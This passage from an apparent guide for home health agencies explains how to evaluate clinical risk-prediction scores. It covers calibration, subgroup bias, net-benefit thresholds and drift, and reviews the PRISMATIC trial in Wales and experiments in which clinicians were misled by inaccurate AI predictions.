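If the slope is close to 1, adjusting the intercept is enough. If it isn't, the analyst can adjust both, and should then check the correction on later patients, because it will always fit the data it came from. Neither correction can improve an AUC of 0.57, because recalibration changes the percentages but leaves the patients in the same order.

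The analyst should then repeat the comparison for groups such as Black patients, patients who speak little English and people living alone. A tool that overstates risk for one group and understates it for another can still be right on average. The analyst should interpret results for small groups cautiously, because if 10 of 100 patients go to hospital, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

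### When the score predicts the wrong thing

A subgroup check can miss bias in the outcome that a score predicts. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra help from nurses and care managers. The score predicted future healthcare costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients.

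But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

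The developer confirmed the result on its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. New York State regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score, in a letter to stop using it unless the company could show that the score did not discriminate.

Hospitalisation is a better measure of need than cost, but it has a similar weakness. Someone who stays at home because she fears the bill, or because nobody else can look after her husband, counts as not needing hospital. If such patients are more common in one group, the model will score that group as lower risk, and a calibration plot for that group won't show the problem. An agency could compare groups on a second measure, such as the share of patients with the same score whose symptoms have worsened by their next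 visit.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how the benefit of a needed visit compares with the cost of a needless one. If the benefit is nine times the cost, a visit is just worth making at a risk of 1 in 10. For a phone call, with the 20-to-1 ratio assumed earlier, the threshold would be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

Net benefit uses this judgement to compare different rules for choosing patients. The formula is:

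net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which a visit is worth making. With p at 10%, the last term is 0.1/0.9, so each needless visit counts one-ninth as much as a needed one.

The table covers 1,000 patients at the agency from the calibration example. Of these, 40 go to hospital, and the dashboard overstates everyone's risk. The numbers of patients visited are invented. The last column is the net benefit multiplied by 1,000.

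| Whom nurses visit | Visits | Patients heading for hospital | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 40 | −66.7 |
| Dashboard risk of 10% or more | 260 | 30 | 4.4 |
| Dashboard risk of 19% or more | 120 | 22 | 11.1 |

In the last row, for every 1,000 patients, 22 visits go to patients who would be hospitalised and 98 go to patients who would not. The net benefit is 0.022 − 0.098/9, or about 0.011, which is equivalent to finding 11 patients per 1,000 who would be hospitalised, with no unnecessary visits.

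An agency that relied on the dashboard's percentages would visit every patient scored at 10% or more and get less than half of that benefit. The higher threshold misses eight more patients who go to hospital but avoids 132 needless visits, which is worthwhile if one needed visit counts as much as avoiding nine needless ones. If it counted as much as avoiding 20, the lower threshold would be better. Managers and clinicians should therefore agree on the ratio before they see the results, since it is easy to pick one afterwards that makes the software look worthwhile.

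Calculating net benefit also means assuming that a visit helps patients who are heading for hospital. A silent trial can't test that assumption, because staff never act on the scores.

### Drift, and good care that looks like a bad prediction

A score that passes the trial can still lose accuracy over time, which statisticians call drift. The agency may start taking patients from a different hospital, nurses may change how they fill in OASIS after a change in payment, or the vendor may update the model. A simple monthly check is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of hospitalisations. If the total is 40 and the score is still accurate, the actual number will usually fall between about 28 and 52. A single month at 50 could therefore be chance, but four in a row would suggest that the score is underestimating risk.

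Once staff can see the scores, the check becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the tool correctly gives 200 patients a 12% risk, so 24 of them would go to hospital under usual care. Nurses visit them all because their risk is above the 10% threshold, and the visits prevent a third of the admissions. Only 16 patients (8%) go to hospital, so the tool seems to overstate risk on a calibration plot.

If an analyst then recalibrates the tool, it will give similar patients a risk of 8%, which is below the threshold. Nurses will stop making the extra visits, and the number of patients going to hospital will rise to 24 again. The original prediction looked wrong because the extra visits had kept some patients out of hospital, but it was right about what would happen without those visits.

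If hospitalisations are lower than predicted only above the threshold, where staff act on the score, the visits may be working. A shortfall at every level of risk is more likely to come from a change in the patients or the data. Results from the silent trial are also worth keeping as a record of what happened before staff saw any scores. When there are too few nurses to visit everyone, an agency could hide the scores of a small random group of patients from staff and compare that group with the rest, though it would need ethical approval and a way for staff to respond to obvious danger.

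Staff behaviour can also feed back into the score. If a model counts calls to the family as a sign of risk, a high score may prompt a nurse to call, and the call may raise the score further even though the patient's health has not changed.

### What developers have to disclose

Since the start of 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with it. This "model card" covers how the developer built the tool, how well it performs and whether anyone has tested it externally. Developers don't have to publish the model card, but they must publish a summary of how they manage the tools' risks.

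Most of these duties end on 28 December 2026. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, published a rule called HTI-5 in October. It removes the requirements that developers disclose information about their predictive tools and manage the tools' risks, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers can still provide the information voluntarily.

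ONC justifies the change partly by citing developers, who say most clinical users did not engage with the material. It also expects developers to spend the savings on new technology. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

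Low use by clinicians is a weak argument for removing the model card. The developers may well be right that few nurses read it between visits, but whoever chooses the software or sets the threshold needs it most, and might read it only once.

The old rule gave home health agencies limited protection because it applied to certified software. The Medicare payment incentives that lead hospitals and doctors to buy certified systems don't extend to home health agencies, so home health vendors have less reason to seek certification.

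ONC may return to AI oversight in its next proposed rule, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of 2026. Until then, much depends on what customers negotiate, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out. Before 28 December, an agency with certified software should save any model cards it can still get. In its next contract, it could ask for the hospitalisation rate among the patients used to build the tool, a calibration plot, and notice before the vendor changes the model. It should also insist on the right to export every score with its date and time, which it needs to run a silent trial.

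## A risk score that raised emergency admissions in Wales

A silent trial can show that a score is accurate, but not that patients do better once staff act on it. PRISMATIC, a randomised trial in south Wales, tested whether patients did better when staff used a tool called PRISM. The trial took place in general practice, not home care. PRISM ranked patients by their risk of an emergency admission so that practices could look after more of them at home. The researchers concluded that it increased emergency admissions. The evidence for an increase is weaker than they suggest, but there is no sign in their figures that PRISM reduced admissions.

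### PRISM and its accuracy

PRISM estimated each patient's chance of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. Its developers used the anonymised records of 300,000 people, a tenth of the Welsh population, and kept the 37 variables that best predicted these admissions. Each month the software sorted a practice's patients into four groups: the 0.5% with the highest scores, the next 4.5%, the next 15% and the remaining 80%. The trial's 2013 protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, matched each group to a type of care, from individual case management at the top to prevention at the bottom. But the practices received no extra staff to provide this care.

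The score predicted reasonably well. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of 0.749, similar to other such tools, although PRISM overstated risk in the lowest-risk group and understated it in higher-risk groups. The AUC would probably be lower among home care patients, because the average patient in the trial was 41, and it is easier to rank a healthy 30-year-old below a frail 85-year-old than to rank two frail 85-year-olds.

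### The trial and its results

PRISMATIC had a stepped wedge design, in which all 32 practices started without the tool and received it in a random order, a few at a time. The researchers could therefore compare practices that had PRISM with those still waiting for it, and each practice with its own earlier results.

The trial followed 230,099 patients from February 2013 to September 2014. Practices also received two hours of training, a handbook and support from two local GPs. The table shows yearly averages per patient. The differences allow for factors such as age, deprivation and season, so they don't equal one column minus the other. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

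| Per patient per year | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted difference | Adjusted difference on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.005 (−0.007 to 0.016) | 0.011 (0.010 to 0.013) |
| Emergency department visits | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.006 (−0.005 to 0.016) | 0.030 (0.028 to 0.032) |
| Days in hospital | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.010 (−0.051 to 0.031) | 0.029 (0.026 to 0.031) |
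| NHS costs | £1,535 | £1,548 | £76 (£46 to £106) | |

Snooks and colleagues describe the log differences as increases of 1% in emergency admissions, 3% in emergency department visits and 3% in time in hospital. Death rates were similar, at 9.25 per 1,000 patients a year with PRISM and 9.58 without it.

### Did admissions really rise?

In plain averages, admissions rose by one a year for every 200 patients, which chance could easily explain (P=.43), and days in hospital fell slightly. The increases in admissions, emergency department visits and days in hospital shown in the table are statistically significant only on the log scale. The researchers used that scale because most patients had no admissions and a few had many, and logarithms keep those few from dominating the result.

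However, the logarithms can themselves make admissions appear to rise. Patients spent an average of 226 days in the trial without PRISM and 364 days with it. The researchers converted each patient's admissions to a yearly rate, added one and took the logarithm. That calculation gives a higher average for the longer period even if the underlying admission rate stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 patients have emergency admissions at a constant rate of 10 per 100 people a year, and nobody is admitted twice. Over 226 days, 62 of them are admitted, each with a yearly rate of 1.61 (365 divided by 226). Adding one to that rate and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.96, so the average across all 1,000 patients is 0.060. Over 364 days, 100 are admitted, each with a yearly rate of about 1. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the average is 0.069. The average log figure rises by about 0.010 even though the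 admission rate hasn't changed. The trial reported an increase of 0.011.

The real rates were close to the invented one. *Predictive risk stratification model* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018), the full report on the trial, gives the number of admissions in each period. Dividing those numbers by the average time patients spent in each period gives 10.2 admissions per 100 patients a year without PRISM and 10.5 with it. The averages in the table are higher because they give every patient equal weight, so one admission counts as 26 a year if the patient died or left the practice two weeks into the period. Adjusting for season and long-term trend may have removed some of the distortion, but the log analysis does not appear to correct for the unequal periods beyond converting admissions to yearly rates. Much of the reported rise could therefore be an artefact.

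Other published figures make the increase look far larger. NIHR Evidence, which summarises publicly funded health research, reports that 7.1% of patients had an emergency admission with PRISM, compared with 4.7% without it. But patients were followed for about 60% longer with PRISM. The full report adjusts for this difference and still gives statistically significant increases of 44% in the odds of having an emergency admission and 43% in the number of admissions. Those increases are hard to reconcile with a change from 10.2 to 10.5 admissions per 100 patients a year.

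The cost increase is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on logarithms. It was £14 per patient before adjustment and £76, or about 5%, after it. PRISM cost only about 12p per patient. But around three-fifths of the adjusted increase came from the 80% of patients with the lowest scores, whom practices had little reason to look up.

The trial gives better evidence that PRISM did not prevent many admissions. The plain averages make a fall of more than about 4% across the whole population unlikely. For the top 0.5% of patients, the averages are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a third. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether practices helped or harmed the patients they reviewed.

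### Was PRISM used enough to matter?

Staff at all 32 practices combined logged in to PRISM 260 times, or about eight times per practice. Only two practices were still using it by the final interviews. Most had used it to print a list of their highest-risk patients for a payment scheme and then stopped.

PRISM was used so little that it is hard to attribute a rise across the whole population to it. An extra 0.005 admissions per patient comes to about 1,100 a year in the practices with PRISM. The top group had about 900 patients by then, so if their reviews had caused the whole increase, each patient would have had, on average, more than one extra admission a year. The rates below, calculated from the trial's counts, show no such increase.

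| PRISM group | Admissions per 100 patients a year without PRISM | With PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Next 15% | 19 | 21 |
| Next 4.5% | 53 | 56 |
| Top 0.5% | 157 | 150 |

These rates are unadjusted. The researchers assigned patients to groups at the start, and people who have just been very ill often need less hospital care later, so the top group's rate might have fallen anyway. Snooks and colleagues report that the effect increased with risk, but they base this on the log figures, and the unequal periods inflate those figures most in groups with many admissions.

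Counting logins may also understate PRISM's influence, because a printed list can affect care for months. One practice marked its high-risk patients' notes so that receptionists would always book those patients with their preferred GP. Still, a list of the 0.5% of patients at highest risk seems unlikely to have changed the care of everyone else.

### Caution and unmet need

Snooks and colleagues suggest that PRISM and the payments alerted GPs to unmet needs and made them readier to send patients to hospital. The interviews offer some evidence for both effects. One GP said that an unexpectedly high score made him take notice and wonder why the patient was so high on the list. Another, interviewed before the trial, expected to be able to cite the score as the reason for admitting a patient, or for not admitting one. A high-risk label could plausibly make doctors more cautious in this way, because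 they may fear having to justify sending a "high risk" patient home.

Only one GP linked the reviews directly to more admissions. His practice had invited some patients in to write care plans, then admitted them "because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". The practice seems to have been responding to illness it had discovered more than to a risk label. Other GPs said they found problems during the reviews that they had not been dealing with, which led to more monitoring and referrals. One of them pointed out that the referrals could then raise a patient's score.

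GPs generally thought that PRISM had not affected admissions. Several said that they sent few patients to hospital and that most emergency admissions came through emergency departments. If so, greater caution among GPs could have only a limited effect on the total. The scores probably did not alarm many patients either, because GPs seldom disclosed them. One GP said he did not share scores because patients would take a high risk of admission to mean a high risk of being ill and would use every service more.

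The trial's questionnaires give no clear evidence that patients' health improved, as it might have if the reviews met real needs. Physical health scores rose by 1.5 points (95% CI 0.8 to 2.2), but the published scores also show the highest-risk patients as physically healthier than the lowest-risk ones. This is so implausible that somebody may have reversed the scale, in which case physical health would have declined. A combined measure of physical and mental health did not change, and satisfaction with care fell slightly.

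### Full services and a payment deadline

When GPs did find a patient who needed help at home, they often had nowhere to refer them. One described ringing a community team about a nursing home resident who had stopped drinking. The GP spent ten minutes reaching the right person, who said the team was booked for two days, so the resident had to go to hospital. Another GP said district nurses had hardly responded to the practice's reviews. The health board had planned to give practices more access to community teams during the trial, but this did not happen.

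The shortage helps explain why PRISM didn't reduce admissions. It could also have contributed to the increase if the reviews found more patients who needed urgent care and only hospitals had room for them. But it can't explain the increase by itself, because the same teams were overstretched before practices had the tool.

The payments came from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which rewards practices for meeting targets. In 2013–14 it paid Welsh practices to identify the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, review them and plan their care. Practices in the trial received the money throughout but did not have to do this work until they had PRISM. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the paid reviews, and no analysis of its data can fully separate the two.

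The payments also determined which patients practices looked at. Many GPs already knew their sickest patients and felt they were doing all they could for them. They thought patients in the next risk groups down had more to gain, but the scheme didn't pay for those reviews and nobody reported doing them. One GP said the payment requirements had "hijacked" the tool. Practices that received PRISM well before the deadline were more likely to explore it, for example by looking for people with lung disease whose scores were rising.

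### What the trial can say about over-trust

Suppose a GP visits an 82-year-old with a bad cough. Without PRISM, he might prescribe antibiotics and phone the next day. Because she is on the high-risk list, he sends her to hospital. Being on the list has helped her if she has pneumonia and would have collapsed overnight. But if she has a cold and catches an infection on the ward, he has given the list too much weight. Either case would be counted in PRISMATIC as one extra admission.

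The researchers did not record whether each admission was necessary or whether the GP would have made the same decision without the score, and they would have needed to know both to find over-trust. Similar death rates make a large benefit or a large harm to survival less likely, but they are weak evidence of whether individual admissions were justified.

Most GPs interviewed wanted to interpret the PRISM score using what they knew about the patient, and one dismissed some surprising scores as the product of bad hospital coding, so the interviews don't suggest that GPs deferred to it. Under-use was a more common problem, as in the New York medication trial. Staff also overlooked patients outside the top group, but because of time and money, not because a lower score had reassured them.

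A high-risk label could have a stronger effect in home healthcare. A worried GP can examine the patient before deciding, while a care manager on the phone may have no nurse free until the next day. Sending the patient to the emergency department may then seem the only safe choice. This is an inference, since nobody in the trial worked in that position. But before switching the scores on, an agency would be wise to decide what staff should do about a high score and check that they have the capacity to do it.

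### Accurate scores elsewhere, and PRISMATIC 2

Better prediction would not necessarily have helped. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on a machine learning score for hospital emergency departments. The score had an AUC of 0.84, well above PRISM's, but doctors changed their treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients in the group with the score, and admissions were similar in the group without it. These doctors could already examine patients and order tests, so a score could add less than it might for a remote care manager.

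Snooks and colleagues cite a review of 36 case management programmes, which give extra support to high-risk patients. The review found no positive effect on service use and a small improvement in patient satisfaction. Many of the programmes did not use a risk score to choose patients, so poor prediction is unlikely to be the only reason for the weak results.

Wales halted its rollout of PRISM after the trial, but similar tools were still widely used in the rest of the UK, according to Medical Xpress (2021). England had committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to a scheme in which practices listed and managed high-risk patients. More than 95% of practices joined, and most of them used risk tools, but a planned national evaluation never took place. Scotland has since developed a new version of its own score from the records of about 4.8 million residents. *Development and assessment of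 a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that the new version predicts better than earlier ones and describes plans to use it nationwide.

A follow-up study, PRISMATIC 2, should help show whether the Welsh result holds elsewhere. It was due to finish in July 2025, but its team does not appear to have published any findings, and the project page, PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, lists its outputs as still to follow.

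PRISMATIC 2 uses national data to compare emergency admissions, emergency department visits and days in hospital before and after risk tools became available in more than 200 areas of England. The areas introduced them at different times, which should help separate the tools' effects from national trends. But the study is not randomised, and an area that installed the software may hardly have used it. The researchers also planned to interview 48 staff at 16 practices about whether GPs had become more willing to admit patients. Those interviews could reveal changes GPs noticed in themselves, but GPs might struggle to recall a gradual increase in caution years later.

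## An experiment on nurses given misleading predictions

The PRISMATIC researchers could not tell whether GPs gave the score too much weight, because nobody recorded what the GPs would have decided without it. An experiment at Ohio State University made that comparison by asking people to judge patient cases with and without an AI prediction. They judged cases more accurately when the predictions were good, but with the worst predictions they could barely tell an emergency from a stable patient.

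Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They also describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates, with varying amounts of clinical training, according to *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025).

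### What participants saw and rated

Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results, laid out to help the participant judge whether the patient would stay stable. One condition showed only this information. A second added a solid red bar showing the AI's estimated percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care. A third highlighted the data most relevant to the patient's condition but left out the prediction, and a fourth included both.

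The participant then rated her concern for the patient on a scale of about ten points. Her performance depended on how much higher she rated patients who turned out to be emergencies than those who did not. Someone who gave every patient an 8 would have shown concern for all the emergencies, but her ratings would not have helped in deciding whom to see first.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% is possible if the percentages describe changes in the gap, as the invented ratings below show.

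| | Average concern for emergencies | Average concern for others | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | |
| Accurate prediction | 7.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 | +60% |
| Misleading prediction | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | −100% |
| Misleading prediction, worse result | 5.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 | −120% |

At −100%, participants are equally worried about emergencies and non-emergencies. Beyond that, they worry more about the patients who are fine. This reading is an inference from the caption of the researchers' chart, which defines the change relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. It also fits the researchers' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. If it is right, the range of 96% to 120% goes from almost no distinction to a mild reversal. The percentages don't show how many points the ratings moved,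 and if the gap between the ratings was small without AI, a modest shift could have eliminated it.

### Wrong about the easy cases

In the Ohio State cases, the algorithm struggled with some patients whom nurses without AI assessed easily, so participants had a good chance to catch its mistakes. But when they saw misleading predictions for those patients, they assessed them wrongly too. Catching such mistakes is the usual reason given for leaving a nurse in charge.

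Further analysis suggested that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. The highlighting did not keep them from being misled, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the red bar "swept everything else away". Highlighting alone also helped or harmed judgement, but less strongly.

Morey and his co-authors at Ohio State think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, not that participants were lazy or had knowingly handed the decision to the AI. This differs from the least-effort explanation of automation bias. If they are right, telling staff to pay more attention will do little good. In their hypothetical example, a hospital nurse moves on from a patient labelled "low risk" and only later notices that his heart rate had been climbing for hours.

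It is less clear that participants trusted the tool more than it deserved. People using a tool that is usually right should give its predictions some weight, and they will then do badly on cases chosen partly because the tool gets them wrong. The researchers wanted a mix of strong, mediocre and poor predictions, so bad ones were probably more common in the experiment than they would be in use. Still, participants had good evidence of their own on the easy cases, and they lost the whole distinction there, which suggests that they gave that evidence too little weight.

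### Doctors who stopped unsafe advice

Physicians in a London experiment were much better at resisting bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran et al., 2025) reports on 38 intensive care physicians who each treated six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. After assessing each patient, the physician chose doses of fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommended doses, which the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system, and the physician could revise the original doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were far too high or too low.

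The researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if it were about to go to the patient automatically. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, letting through about 13 of 76. In about six of those 13 cases, they didn't ask for a senior opinion either. The paper's abstract gives 92%, which includes cases where they asked for a senior opinion without stopping the advice. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so part of the 83% may reflect general wariness rather than an ability to spot danger.

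The errors were also fairly easy to spot. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped. The physicians were under no time pressure, had already committed to their own doses, and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. A care manager looking at a 5% risk of hospitalisation has no comparable warning sign, because the number looks reasonable whether or not the patient is about to deteriorate.

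Physicians who rejected a recommendation could still have moved towards it. The researchers measured this influence as follows:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a physician first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 and settled on 200, the recommendation's influence would be 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, although an experiment with 38 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The two experiments are therefore less contradictory than they look. The Ohio State measure includes every shift in judgement, whereas the 83% counts a physician as a success even if they moved a quarter of the way towards a dangerous dose before stopping the recommendation.

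Asking for help was an important safeguard, especially for physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience, who wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. But two junior physicians who had stopped an unsafe recommendation allowed it after the "nurse", following a script, argued against their decision. A care manager who works alone avoids this pressure but may have no colleague to ask for a second opinion.

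### From students at a screen to care managers

Experienced nurses might have done better than the participants in the Ohio State study. The researchers allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle the question. Other research suggests that experience reduces over-trust but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

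A study of wound assessment, a routine part of home nursing, had similar results. Tajima (2026) reports in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* that 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around wounds. Correct AI advice raised their odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate. Those with more work experience were less likely to be misled.

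Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done even worse without the course.

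The small number of cases is a more serious weakness than the small number of licensed nurses. With 462 participants, the researchers could estimate precisely how people responded to these ten patients. But only some of the ten can have had badly misleading predictions, and other misleading cases might have produced a much smaller fall in performance, or a larger one.

Participants also could not check a prediction against the patient. Scientific American describes a Nevada emergency nurse, Adam Hart, whose hospital's software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, but when he examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys might not be able to clear the extra fluid. A nurse who saw only a risk score would not have known to hold off on the fluids.

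A care manager can't examine the patient, but unlike the Ohio State participants, she can phone. This should protect her patients from some false alarms, because a high score prompts a call and the call may show that the patient is well. It protects them much less when the score is wrongly low, because a low score makes her less worried and so less likely to call.

The estimate from Axxess's figures suggested that wrongly low scores are also an ordinary part of home care, even when the tool works properly. A dashboard that labels a 15% risk "low" may influence a care manager much as a misleading red bar influenced the students.

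A tool that makes some bad predictions may still help overall. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a year-long trial with more than 60,000 hospital patients, in which an early warning tool called CONCERN reduced the risk of death by over 35%. The Ohio State participants also did much better when the prediction was right. Whether a tool helps an agency's staff overall depends on how often it is badly wrong and how much harm results when they believe those predictions.

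### Testing staff and tool together

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that an organisation should test the people and the tool together, on cases where the tool performs well, moderately and poorly, and examine each kind separately. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) presents these as minimum requirements for using AI where safety is critical. The researchers' method, Joint Activity Testing, plots the performance of the human-machine team against the difficulty of the cases to find where performance collapses. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say the aim is to anticipate how the team will handle untested situations. Ten cases may be too few for that. The researchers also have an interest in the method, which Ohio State University promotes for commercial use in its own *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*.

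They admit that such tests are slow and expensive, so a manager might prefer a simple accuracy standard. Tajima used a simulation to calculate that a tool would need to be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses use AI for complex decisions. At that accuracy, the simulated nurses follow the tool about 94% of the time, so their error rate is almost the same as the tool's. But the data on how far people rely on AI came from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says they need testing with nurses. The standard would also be too easy to meet where the predicted event is rare, as emergency visits were in the Presage trial.

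A home care agency could run its own small test of how its managers and the risk score perform together. Suppose it has 20 care managers and has kept the scores from a silent trial. It picks 12 past patients from a branch where none of the managers work: four for whom the score was clearly right, four for whom it was middling and four for whom it was badly wrong. Within each set of four, two patients went to hospital and two stayed at home. The managers see each record as it stood on the day of the score.

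Each manager reviews six patients with the score and six without it, and the agency varies which six, so that ten managers rate each patient under each condition. They rate their concern from 0 to 10 and decide whether to call, send a nurse or do nothing. The results might look like this:

| Quality of the score | Gap without the score | Gap with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly right | 3.0 | 4.8 | +60% |
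| Middling | 3.0 | 3.3 | +10% |
| Badly wrong | 3.0 | −0.3 | −110% |

Suppose that in ordinary use 60% of scores are clearly right, 30% are middling and 10% are badly wrong. The average gap with the score is then 3.84, 28% better than without it. A manager who saw only that average would probably turn the scores on for everyone, without learning that staff stop making the distinction at all for one patient in ten.

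A test of this size can detect a large drop but not a small change. If ratings of similar patients typically vary by about two points, the change in each row has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. The 3.3-point drop in the last row is much larger than that, but the 0.3-point rise for middling scores could easily be chance. An agency with four care managers would have to pool its results with those of other agencies.

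The agency could also let managers ask for a phone call during the test. A colleague would have a short script for each patient, based on what the family or aide reported at the time, and read it out only if asked. For the two patients with wrongly low scores who went to hospital, the agency could then compare how many managers ask for the call when the score is on the screen with how many ask when it isn't.

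If the scores do suppress those calls, the agency can look for something the failures have in common, such as an out-of-date assessment, and ask the vendor to fix it. But Morey, Rayo and Woods warn against relying on such patches, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. They would put more effort into helping staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

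## Ways of arranging human review

An agency can reduce the harm from bad predictions without improving the software, by changing what staff see and when they see it. One option is to hide the predictions most likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians were more accurate when bad predictions were hidden than when they were shown. But when the predictions were hidden, the clinicians left more patients without a needed treatment than when they worked without AI.

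### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

The participants were mostly doctors, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. After reading the history, test results and chest X-ray, the clinician rated how likely each cause was and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

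Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. In the other six, software scored each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to a version that replaced unreliable scores with the message "the model defers to you". They chose which 28 of the 135 scores to hide by checking the scores against the right answers. The model was right on only about 10% of those 28. Software in real use would have to estimate which scores were wrong without those answers, so it would hide some good ones and show some bad ones.

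The table covers only the diagnoses with unreliable scores. It gives missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and needless treatments as a share of the treatments they didn't need.

| | No AI | Unreliable score shown | Unreliable score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
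| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores restored most of the accuracy lost in diagnosis but less than half of that lost in treatment. It removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses was not.

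The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste in the later cases could explain part of the rise. The comparison between hidden and visible scores doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned those groups at random.

Selective prediction, which hides some scores, still gave the best results overall. When the software's scores were reliable, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% with every score shown and 83% with selective prediction. A weighted average over the 107 reliable and 28 unreliable scores gives about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with selective prediction. The value of this gain depends on how much worse it is to miss a treatment than to give a needless one.

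### Why a blank can look like good news

After the three cases without AI and before seeing any scores, clinicians in the selective group had to pass a check confirming that when the tool deferred, it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves. Many may still have taken a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, much as staff learn to trust the absence of an alert.

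Jabbour and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that heart failure comes to mind more easily if the screen shows a high score for it and nothing for pneumonia. The message also made cases seem slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI), which may have led clinicians to second-guess a sound first impression. The experiment can't distinguish between the three explanations.

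The effect could be stronger in home care. The clinicians had to enter a judgement about every condition, including those with no score, but a care manager doesn't have to do anything about a patient without a score. If the dashboard sorts patients by risk, that patient may be at the bottom of the list or missing from it.

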